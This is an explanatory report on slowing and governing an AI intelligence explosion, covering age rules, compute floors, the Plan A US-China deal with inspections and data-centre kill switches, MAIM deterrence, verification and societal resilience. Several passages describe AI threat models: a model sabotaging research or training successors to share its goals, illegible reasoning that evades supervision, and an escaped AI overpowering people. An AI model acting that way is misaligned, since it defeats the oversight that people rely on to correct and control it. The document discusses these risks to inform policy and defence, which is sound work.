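The age rule would make each model wait nine months before helping to build its successors. Unlike a compute floor, this would set a minimum length for each cycle of improvement. Ord showed that such a minimum rules out infinite growth in finite time. Progress could still become much faster than today's, since people and older models would keep working.

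In the AI Futures Project's model, the age rule also allows faster progress than compute floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Companies would probably release new models to the public before using them for research, giving society more time to respond.

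Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a takeoff would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, six of 90 days about a year and a half, and six of nine months four and a half years. The actual delays would be shorter, because a company could continue research with older models while it waited. Even so, the difference between 14 days and nine months is large enough to determine whether a legislature would have useful time to act.

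### Deciding what counts as AI research

An age rule requires auditors to recognise AI research. Designing a new training method obviously counts, but a company might also use a new model to generate training data or help its finance department. felipecalerof suggests counting any computing power the company controls, or any outside AI service it pays for, if the results help its research. A company then couldn't avoid the rule by using a competitor's newest model. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify this work with some practice.

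Companies need to test and monitor new models, and safety researchers have good reason to study them. But exempting these activities would make the auditors' job harder, because a company could disguise capabilities work as any of them. The AI Futures Project favors removing the exemptions if they prove too easy to abuse. The government could also confine safety research to the published share, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge its purpose.

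Compute floors have a different loophole: a company could sell computing power to an outside firm, which would use the company's models to generate training data, select the best examples and sell them back. The computing power would count towards the 70% for customers even though it was helping to train the next model. The company could also train on the records of its ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors check compliance. Companies might also generate large amounts of data before a temporary restriction began, or split into smaller firms to stay below a cap on research.

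The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure the speed of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. This is a serious problem for an agreement between states that refuse inspections. It matters less within one country, where the law can require companies to admit auditors.

Freedom Bunker also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, who worries that the officials in charge of slowing AI could misuse their power. Fixed shares and waiting periods would leave officials less discretion than a risk estimate would. Amodei's proposal to let an agency extend the wait would restore some of that discretion, so the law would need to specify when an extension is justified.

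### Whether slowing at home would let China win

Trump objects that Chinese companies would catch up while American companies slowed down. But an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and *distil* American models, training their own systems on the American models' answers. This is why the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to close a four-to-eight-month lead if American companies stopped.

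The two estimates imply that Chinese companies, without new American work to learn from, would progress at between a third and two thirds of the current American pace. Take a six-month lead and half the pace as a middle case. Suppose also that China's gains from copying shrink in proportion to any American slowdown. The United States could then use its lead in different ways:

| American pace | Time until China catches up | American progress in that time | Delay gained |
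|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| Half the current pace | 24 months | 12 months' worth | 12 months |
| Three quarters of the current pace | 48 months | 36 months' worth | 12 months |

The calculation is crude and leaves out the acceleration of a takeoff, but it shows that the lead allows only a limited amount of delay. Going slower uses up that delay sooner without adding to it, so the timing of a slowdown is especially important. In the worked example, a compute floor that made every doubling take twice as long would use up 12 months of delay before the fourth of nine doublings ended. An age rule would leave more of the delay for later.

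The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile from about the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now. Waiting would preserve more of the American lead, but AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one. They all favour trying a moderate version immediately, such as a safety floor of 5 to 20%, so that companies and auditors gain experience.

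The risk of theft is a reason both for and against slowing down. American companies can't yet keep a determined state out of their systems, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If companies slowed down while improving their security, the United States might have a larger lead when it built such a model than if it had raced. But felipecalerof points out that a slowdown also gives thieves more time to steal the dangerous models that already exist.

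*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. This argument is strong if AI progress is gradual, but in a fast takeoff, a small lead could become very large before those other factors made much difference.

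China might choose to slow down as well. The AI Futures Project says that if China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing the lead. For that to work, the US government would have to know how advanced China's unreleased systems were, and act while the United States was still ahead.

Speeding up would also be dangerous in itself. The proposed floors would leave companies an effective 10% of their compute for improving capabilities, and that share could rise severalfold almost at once if the government lifted them. Ending an age rule would let the newest models start building their successors immediately. The AI Futures Project worries about this kind of overhang mainly under international agreements, which could last much longer. But a domestic slowdown that ended because China was catching up would release the overhang when AI systems were more capable than ever and neither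 country wanted to wait. The group estimates that an agreement that also slowed China could gain years or even decades.

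## Agreements and deterrence between rival states

An agreement between the United States and China would gain time only if each government expected the other to keep it. People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more hopeful than that, because nobody gains from winning a race to a superintelligence that kills everyone.

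### When holding back is the best reply

Carlsmith imagines that your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country rushes alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the resulting world order is between the other two in value.

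The best choice depends on how much a government values each outcome, which Carlsmith leaves open. As an illustration, give extinction a score of 0 and a world order led by your country a score of 100. Suppose that the order that follows if both hold back is worth the average of the two countries' orders, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected scores are then:

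| Value you give to a rival-led order | Both hold back | Only you rush | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | How sure you must be that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 25 | No confidence is enough |
| 20 | 54 | 50 | 8 | 29 | 84% |
| 50 | 67.5 | 50 | 20 | 35 | 46% |

A government that thinks a rival-led world would be as bad as extinction faces a prisoner's dilemma, and should rush no matter what the rival does. If it values that world at more than about 11, its best choice is to match the rival, holding back if the rival does and rushing if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this second case a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to give up.

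The last column shows why inspections matter even if both governments sincerely want to go slowly. A government that values a rival-led order at 20 has to be 84% sure that the other side is holding back, and it probably couldn't be that sure without inspections. Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling, since a country that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

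If two racing projects could fail independently, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction would be 80%. For a government that values a rival-led order at 50, joining the race would then score 15 and staying out would score 20, so it should hold back even if the rival rushes.

In the illustration, if a rival-led order is worth 20, a government does better by rushing alone unless it puts the risk of doing so above 46%. If that order is worth 50, the threshold is about 33%. Many AI researchers would put the risk much lower, and a leader who agreed with them would rush even if he trusted his rival completely. Carlsmith accepts that someone who rejects the risk might neither hold back nor want an agreement. A treaty therefore requires that both governments believe the danger is large, or that some penalty makes rushing unattractive anyway.

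### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal that combines inspections with a penalty. It is a story set between the present and 2040, with long supplements on how each part would work. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The American government in the story makes the choices the group recommends, while China and other countries follow their own interests. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as delaying it to 2040.

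Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, a blogger who wrote a little of the text, and the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describe roughly these steps:

1. **Both countries declare their computing power.** They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. Inspectors trace older chips through sales records, and the group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
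2. **All new training stops for a time.** Existing models keep serving customers while the governments negotiate, and inspectors check that data centres are only running models.
3. **Training resumes, but in the open.** Companies may train only in data centres that inspectors from several countries monitor, and they must publish their research and training records. They keep the weights of the finished models secret, because a hidden project or a terrorist group could use them.
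4. **The governments raise a shared limit on capability together.** In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres.
5. **Each side can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down.** The group calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.
6. **Development continues to superintelligence** once people are very sure that AI systems are aligned, which happens around 2040 in the story.

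Plan A includes more than one pause, but AI development continues overall. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, told Lawfare that the plan differs from stopping until 2040 and then going as fast as possible, because capabilities keep rising under control throughout the 2030s. In the plan's scenario, AI systems match top professionals in nearly every field by 2035, and the economy grows so fast that countries consider limiting growth to one doubling a year.

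The group prefers this to a full shutdown mainly because it doesn't expect any deal to last. Alexander points to the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. If a shutdown collapsed after ten years with the alignment problem unsolved, the race would restart, possibly in worse political conditions. The group is still sympathetic to a shutdown, and told readers to prefer one if they think a deal would be stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety.

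Hidden chips also limit how long either arrangement can last. The group calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith estimated a shorter catch-up time for a similar project, but assumed that algorithms would keep improving at their recent pace, which Plan A is meant to slow. However, the plan also calls for publishing every new algorithm, so the hidden project could read them all.

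Nate Soares of MIRI doubts Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Soares still calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Soares hopes that attempting the plan would produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

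### A faster explosion if the deal fails

Under Plan A, software progress largely stops just before an intelligence explosion, while countries keep building data centres. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought objects that the added computing power would make a later explosion far faster.

In the group's scenario, the world's computing power grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100 times in total, and by about another 100 times by 2040. Davidson uses the group's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The hundredfold increase by 2033 is two tenfold steps, so it would make the explosion about 25 times faster (5 × 5). The 10,000-fold increase by 2040 is four steps, which would make it about 625 times faster (5^4).

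In August, Kokotajlo guessed a lower factor, about three for each tenfold increase. The table applies both figures to a takeoff that would have lasted a year with the original stock of chips.

| When the deal breaks down | Growth in compute | Length of takeoff at 5 times per tenfold | Length of takeoff at 3 times per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
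| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Neither column is a forecast, because both assume that the same factor holds over an untested range of compute and that chips can speed up everything. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that owning more chips doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. A takeoff that needed ten such experiments in sequence would last at least ten weeks. Ord's work on the length of each cycle of improvement supports this objection. A takeoff of 14 hours is very hard to believe, but a government would be almost as helpless in one of ten weeks.

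A country that broke the deal could use not only the extra chips but also, all at once, the algorithms that companies had published and the governments had considered too dangerous. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion, so there would be more projects to watch.

This matters more if the risk without a deal is low, so the people least worried about a fast takeoff have the strongest reason to object to the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Davidson thinks Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

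### Destroying the data centres

The AI Futures Project proposes ensuring that the new computing power doesn't outlast the deal. The new data centres would have kill switches that both governments could use. America's would be built in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country's forces could quickly reach the other's machines, so each owner would probably destroy its own equipment before the other side captured it. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running.

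Davidson has three doubts about this. The first is whether anyone would detect a violation quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a delay of several days may let the cheating country finish, or copy its models and research somewhere safe before it loses its data centres. The country might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.

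A country that planned to cheat could try to prevent the destruction of its data centres by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism and sending troops to defend them. The problem gets harder with more than two leading powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could stop a European project only with China's help.

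Davidson worries most that a government would be able to destroy the data centres and choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation, but under Plan A that same fear would discourage the victim of cheating from acting. China, for example, would know that it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. The losses would be immediate and enormous, and would have to include chip factories and robots to stop the cheating country from soon rebuilding. Davidson notes that Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, has lobbied successfully against limits on its exports, and Davidson expects far more pressure against destroying most of the physical economy.

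Destroying compute could also leave China further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. Each would also keep a protected reserve equal to what it had before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China had 8%. Destroying all compute outside these reserves would increase the US lead over China from about two to one to ten to one. An American president who wanted a larger lead might therefore be tempted to end the deal even without a violation.

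Kokotajlo describes compute destruction as a fail-safe and says countries could carry out the rest of the plan without it, at greater risk. He expects that if a crisis ended the inspections, governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, out of fear of what was happening inside. Kill switches and badly defended sites would let them destroy the compute with less chance of a world war. The fail-safe is a reasonable answer for a deal that collapses openly, but it doesn't help much against a country that cheats in secret while its rival is still deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

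Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that making data centres easy targets could worsen a crisis. A government that feared losing its own might seize or sabotage the other side's first, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove hesitation about destroying them, but it would make a false alarm even more dangerous and require the kind of trustworthy AI that the deal is supposed to give people time to develop.

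Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if scaling up quickly has large benefits and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable, according to hardlyworking1. Nobody has shown that either would be reliable enough.

### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would leave less unused computing power to speed up an intelligence explosion, and would make it easier for each government to pause again later.

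The main drawback is that systems built this way may be harder to supervise. A company with plenty of compute can run a very large model that reasons in readable text, but a company with less may need a smaller, more efficient model that reasons in a form people can't read. Software also spreads more easily than chips, so hidden projects could steal the improvements. Davidson would reduce this problem with better security and by favouring algorithms that need large amounts of compute or particular hardware.

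He isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with the hardware frozen because it would be easier to change course. A government that had frozen its chips could start building later, though this would take time, while one that had already built thousands of data centres would have to destroy them, and the owners would fight to keep them. This seems a good argument as long as nobody knows whether destroying compute would work. One commenter on the group's announcement also favours tight limits on compute supply, and thinks that in many circumstances these could gain 15 to 30 years without trying to stop algorithmic progress.

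Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in both algorithms and computing power. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race that followed, which he thinks would probably end in a single global dictatorship. He considers this far from decisive, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. Kokotajlo sees the spread of power as a benefit, because all the leading companies are now American and a single government could take control of them.

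### Who would settle disputes

Two countries that could see each other's research would still disagree about what was safe. In the Plan A story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other" before Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

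*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is an incomplete agreement because it has detailed rules for monitoring each side and destroying its computers, but no procedure for settling disputes between them. Treaties usually include one so that the outcome doesn't depend only on who can make the better threat. Without one, signatories might face repeated crises in which the last resort is to wreck both economies.

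The omission may be hard to repair, because the United States and China would each reject any procedure that gave the other the final word, and both might refuse to give other countries the deciding vote. The critic also doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal just to avoid falling behind. China is perhaps eight months behind in AI, but it leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month lag could be fatal.

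One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argued that shared information and a mutual threat would improve on the present situation even without a procedure. He conceded that the argument about China's motives would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger in a small gap, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

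The critic answered that the lack of such a procedure would also stop countries from signing. A leader would have to accept a definite new danger, a rival's power to cripple the economy, in return for protection from an uncertain one. The rival might use that power for unrelated reasons, for example if it depended less on AI chips and expected to come out ahead. Radar can detect a missile launch, but countries would have to rely on experts, who are notorious for disagreeing, to judge whether an AI takeoff had begun.

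The monitoring would also cover private uses of AI. The critic warns that governments could read almost anything people asked an AI, since the plan would let inspectors see most of the data in readable form and would ban advanced models that people could run themselves. The author thinks surveillance would be even worse without a deal, and says that Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private use. Protecting privacy would then be up to the two negotiating governments, which would have the least interest in doing so.

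### Deterrence without an agreement

Rival states could try to restrain each other without a deal. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a strategy proposed in 2025, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage to wipe out anything it gained by rushing. Proponents argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers already face this deterrent.

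MAIM doesn't require trust, inspectors or a treaty, and a state could prepare for it alone. But in the illustration with two countries, a government that thinks rushing is fairly safe would still try if sabotage could at worst return its project to where it started. The threat works only if the state would lose much more than its progress, such as its data centres, and a larger penalty makes war more likely.

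A state planning sabotage also has to know when to act. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. It would be especially hard in a software-driven intelligence explosion, which could happen on chips a company already had, so there might be no new data centre or power station for satellites to detect. The state would need spies or hackers inside the company, and would have to judge from partial evidence whether it was seeing ordinary research or the start of an explosion. It might wait too long for proof, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers.

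Plan A would give rival states better information about each other's AI work, since each side would let the other's inspectors in. MAIM is easier to start but leaves states guessing about that work when a mistake matters most. The two could be combined, since a state that expected sabotage might prefer to open its data centres to show its rival that nothing dangerous was going on.

Under another proposal, states would agree in advance to hold an international convention once an expert panel declared that an intelligence explosion had started, and would leave most of the negotiating until then. Leaders who doubt that an explosion is coming could agree to this with little reluctance, since they wouldn't expect to have to keep the promise. States would also avoid having to write detailed rules for systems that nobody has seen yet.

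However, the panel would have to recognise the start of an explosion, which economists can't yet do with confidence even for American companies. To do so, it would need figures that the companies now keep private. If the panel took six months to agree and the convention took another six to write its rules, AI software in the worked example of an intelligence explosion would have doubled in quality nearly four times, and progress would be almost three times as fast as at the start. The convention could work only if development stopped or slowed sharply while states negotiated. States would have to agree in advance on that pause or slowdown and on how to verify it.

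### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI would mainly check that companies accurately described their use of declared computers, that the resulting models passed the required tests, that nobody was using the declared computers for another large project, and that there were no undeclared data centres.

The easiest part of verifying an agreement is finding large data centres, because they can use as much electricity as a city. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other facts that inspectors could check now or soon, including the amount of computing power, how it is divided between training and running models, where it is located, where training data came from, and whether a company has followed the rules on safety evaluations.

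It's much harder to confirm exactly what a computer is doing when its owner wants to hide it. Alexander estimates that the equipment Plan A needs to monitor data centres is one to two years away. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States set up a consortium to build prototypes, offer prizes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's computing power without its cooperation, which would be useful if a deal failed or was never reached.

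A simple ban is easier to check than a rule about which training is safe. For example, Kokotajlo thinks engineers could limit the connections between chips so that a data centre could serve customers but would be extremely inefficient for training. Inspectors would then need to check the cables but not the code. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, although they warn that better AI or new ways to develop it would make the treaty less effective. Plan A could use the simpler checks during its pause, but would need the harder ones as soon as training resumed.

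Better monitoring equipment won't make governments act on what it finds. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in most of the possible failures listed in the plan's appendix, the monitoring works but people ignore it. In these cases, regulators defer to companies, and officials approve weak safety cases because they want to succeed.

The two governments have so far agreed to talk. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. An incident channel could prevent either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable under any of these designs. Plan A would go much further and put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

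After the Hugging Face attack, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt Plan A from 15% to 18%. He regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should first pass serious rules of its own, because China would be more likely to accept limits that American companies were already following.

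## Preparing society instead of restraining developers

A government that wants to slow AI down has to worry about rivals who won't, but it can build vaccine factories or write an emergency plan without anyone else's agreement. Some people therefore think the best use of the time left is to improve society's *resilience*, its ability to absorb shocks and recover from them.

The idea appeals to people who otherwise disagree about AI. Some expect change so fast that institutions will fail unless they prepare now. Others expect gradual change and think society can adapt without drastic limits on developers.

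### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine that everything people discovered or invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People wouldn't have thought any faster, so it would have been like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

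MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not cause a decade like this. They put the chance of an accelerating software feedback loop at roughly even, but their argument works without one:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the research effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because better software let each chip do about 10 times as much and the computing power for running AI grew 2.5-fold.
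2. At some point AI contributes as much research as all human researchers do.
3. Suppose that training runs then stop growing, no feedback loop appears, and AI's research effort grows only fivefold a year. After ten years it would still be about ten million times larger.
4. According to a standard economic model, that would produce more than 300 years of technological progress at the recent pace.

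The model has the same form as the equation for AI software in the worked example of an intelligence explosion, but it describes technology in the whole economy. There, new ideas get harder to find much more quickly. The exponents are λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so r is about 0.3. At that value, technology can't sustain its own acceleration, so the speed-up comes entirely from the large increase in AI research effort. Solving the equation with these inputs gives about 280 years, slightly less than MacAskill and Moorhouse report but still far more than a century.

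Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computing and simulation could advance without them, and that a huge AI workforce could plan each experiment very carefully. In one version of the model, physical labour and equipment account for 30% of research inputs. If those inputs didn't grow, their cautious scenario would still produce about 170 years of progress in a decade.

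However, that version assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, much as optimists about a software explosion assume that labour can replace compute. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade would no longer be clear if AI researchers ran out of work they could do in parallel and had to wait for sequential experiments. Their estimate is plausible but depends heavily on this assumption. Even at a third of the rate they predict, progress would be about three times as fast as today's institutions are used to.

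### Why defence can fall behind

Faster progress wouldn't help attackers and defenders equally. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but defenders would still have to test the vaccine and get billions of doses to people while the virus spread by itself.

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and the total doubles every week. After 13 weeks, the total would be about 820,000. Continued doubling would give nearly seven billion after 26 weeks, so in practice the virus would already have reached most of the people it could infect. If factories needed six months to produce a vaccine, it would come too late even if AI designed it on the first day.

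In software, a fix for a flaw can spread as quickly as a program that exploits it. Chan and colleagues think AI could help both sides of a cyber conflict move at the same speed, but they add that human procedures could still slow defenders down. For example, a hospital may have to test an update before installing it, while an attacker needs nobody's approval.

Some delays come from rules that a government could change in advance, which is much easier than changing them during an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the US regulator to give 15 days' public notice.

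### What has to start early

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing for shocks including mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. Officials can write an emergency plan in weeks, but building what the plan relies on may take years. To support people who suddenly lose their jobs, a government needs legal authority to spend the money and a payment system that can reach them. For an international crisis or an escaped AI system, it needs trained staff, contacts abroad and practice working with the companies involved. The plan can change as AI improves, so governments should begin with the parts that take longest.

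AI tools could help officials make decisions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can install a better model quickly, but only after changing their purchasing rules, securing the computers, agreeing on confidentiality with the developers and training staff. Officials also need experience to know when a model's advice is wrong.

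The same tools could make it easier for a leader to abuse power. A government depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an unlawful order, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating their work would remove part of this check. They suggest requiring government AI to obey the law, publishing information about how it is meant to behave, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check each other. Citizens and civil society groups would also need AI good enough to detect and challenge abuses.

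These limits take time because lawmakers have to settle hard cases, such as how sure an AI system must be that a president's order violates the constitution before it refuses. Waiting also makes agreement less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that almost everyone can support limits on power while nobody knows who will hold it, but that the likely winners will resist once they know who they are.

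They apply the same reasoning to the United States and China, which could agree now that whichever country wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. But the winner might be strong enough to break the agreement, so the two countries would also need some way to enforce it.

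Of all these preparations, **medical countermeasures** probably depend most on physical work. Building factories, running clinical trials and filling stockpiles all take time, and AI can speed up only some of that work. AI may soon be much better than people at finding new drugs, so MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in spending more now on searching for them manually. Governments would probably do more good by spending the money on trial networks and factories that could test and produce whatever AI discovers.

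MacAskill and Moorhouse also want democratic countries to share data centres and the chip supply chain, so that no one country controls all of them. They propose AI tools that check facts and make forecasts. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Introducing such tools early would give them time to build up a good record, so people would trust them more. They also suggest that AI researchers could agree to refuse work at companies that cross certain lines, though researchers would lose most of this bargaining power once AI could do their jobs.

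### If takeoff is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks because they doubt that a fast takeoff is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect because people and businesses had to learn how to use them. They also argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse.

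The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, so one failure can undo it, while resilience spreads the defences across society. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a related reason to prepare even if governments restrict AI. As chips and algorithms improve, capabilities that only a few rich developers have at first will spread to people with much less computing power. Restrictions can delay this, but society has to use the delay to prepare.

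Resilience can also appeal to governments that mainly want to compete. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy.

Governments have nevertheless been slow to invest in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is because resilience requires ordinary policymaking to work better, and politicians find it easier to justify imposing rules on AI companies than on society at large. This is a problem for their own proposal. A government can restrict frontier training by regulating a handful of companies, but to improve resilience it may have to work with every hospital, power company and local authority. A government that does this badly in normal times will probably do worse in a takeoff lasting months.

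The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe on what AI can do won't matter for long. The group expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to slow any such loop. Their newsletter's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why a middle ground between these views is hard to find.

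The two sides still agreed on a good deal of policy. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (AI 2027 is the AI Futures Project's earlier takeoff scenario). They agreed that governments need more technical expertise, that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and that using AI widely can help defenders prepare for threats such as cyberattacks. They also agreed that today's systems shouldn't have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

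In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their sceptical view will have failed if, within the next decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. The essay also quotes an earlier post in which they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. That hasn't happened, but the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision has grown quickly in 2026. Governments should take the possibility of a slow takeoff seriously when they consider measures that would do great harm if takeoff were slow, but they shouldn't rely on that possibility when deciding whether to prepare for a fast one.

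### Limiting what AI can reach

Luuk doubts there will be a fast takeoff because physical experiments take time, and concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can know and do instead of how intelligent they are.

In his simulations, an agent searches for useful ideas by testing one after another. It picks the best available idea with probability β, which stands for its intelligence (and has nothing to do with the β in the growth equations). Otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas are useful, where r again has a different meaning from before. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore

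β + (1 − β) × r

If useful ideas are very rare, r is close to zero and the chance is roughly β. An agent with β = 0.9 then finds useful ideas about nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, which is the largest advantage it can have on any problem. When useful ideas are common, both agents find them easily and the advantage shrinks.

The limit of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for the two agents, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a real superintelligence would be. In the model, every agent also takes the same time per test, although a more intelligent one might design quicker or more informative experiments. The simulations are more useful for showing the effect of compulsory delays. When Luuk added steps that needed outside approval, the intelligent agent's advantage in digital tasks fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

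Requiring every agent to wait for approval reduces the advantage of a faster one. Suppose one agent needs a day for a task and another needs nine, and both must also wait ten days for approval. They finish after 11 and 19 days, so the faster agent's advantage falls from nine times to less than two. Luuk recommends requirements such as approval by several people or a physical key for critical actions. He also wants operators to keep critical knowledge in separate places and give AI systems access only to what they need.

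This advice conflicts with some of the other preparations. To help a government respond faster, an AI system needs access to the government's information, and it would be most useful if it could act without waiting for approval. Companies also want AI agents that can do as much as possible. A government could begin with AI that advises officials and leaves the decisions to them, though its response would be somewhat slower.

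### If an AI system escapes control

The main objection to resilience is that it can't protect people from an escaped superhuman AI that is trying to overpower them. Unlike a natural disaster, such an AI could study society's defences and attack where they were weakest.

How much resilience would help depends on how capable the system is. Suppose an escaped AI has three independent ways to overpower people: a pathogen, a cyberattack and mass persuasion. If each has a 30% chance of working, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. Completely blocking one of them reduces this to 51%, and blocking two reduces it to 30%. But if the AI is so capable that each has a 95% chance, blocking one still leaves a 99.75% chance that at least one of the others will work, and blocking two leaves 95%.

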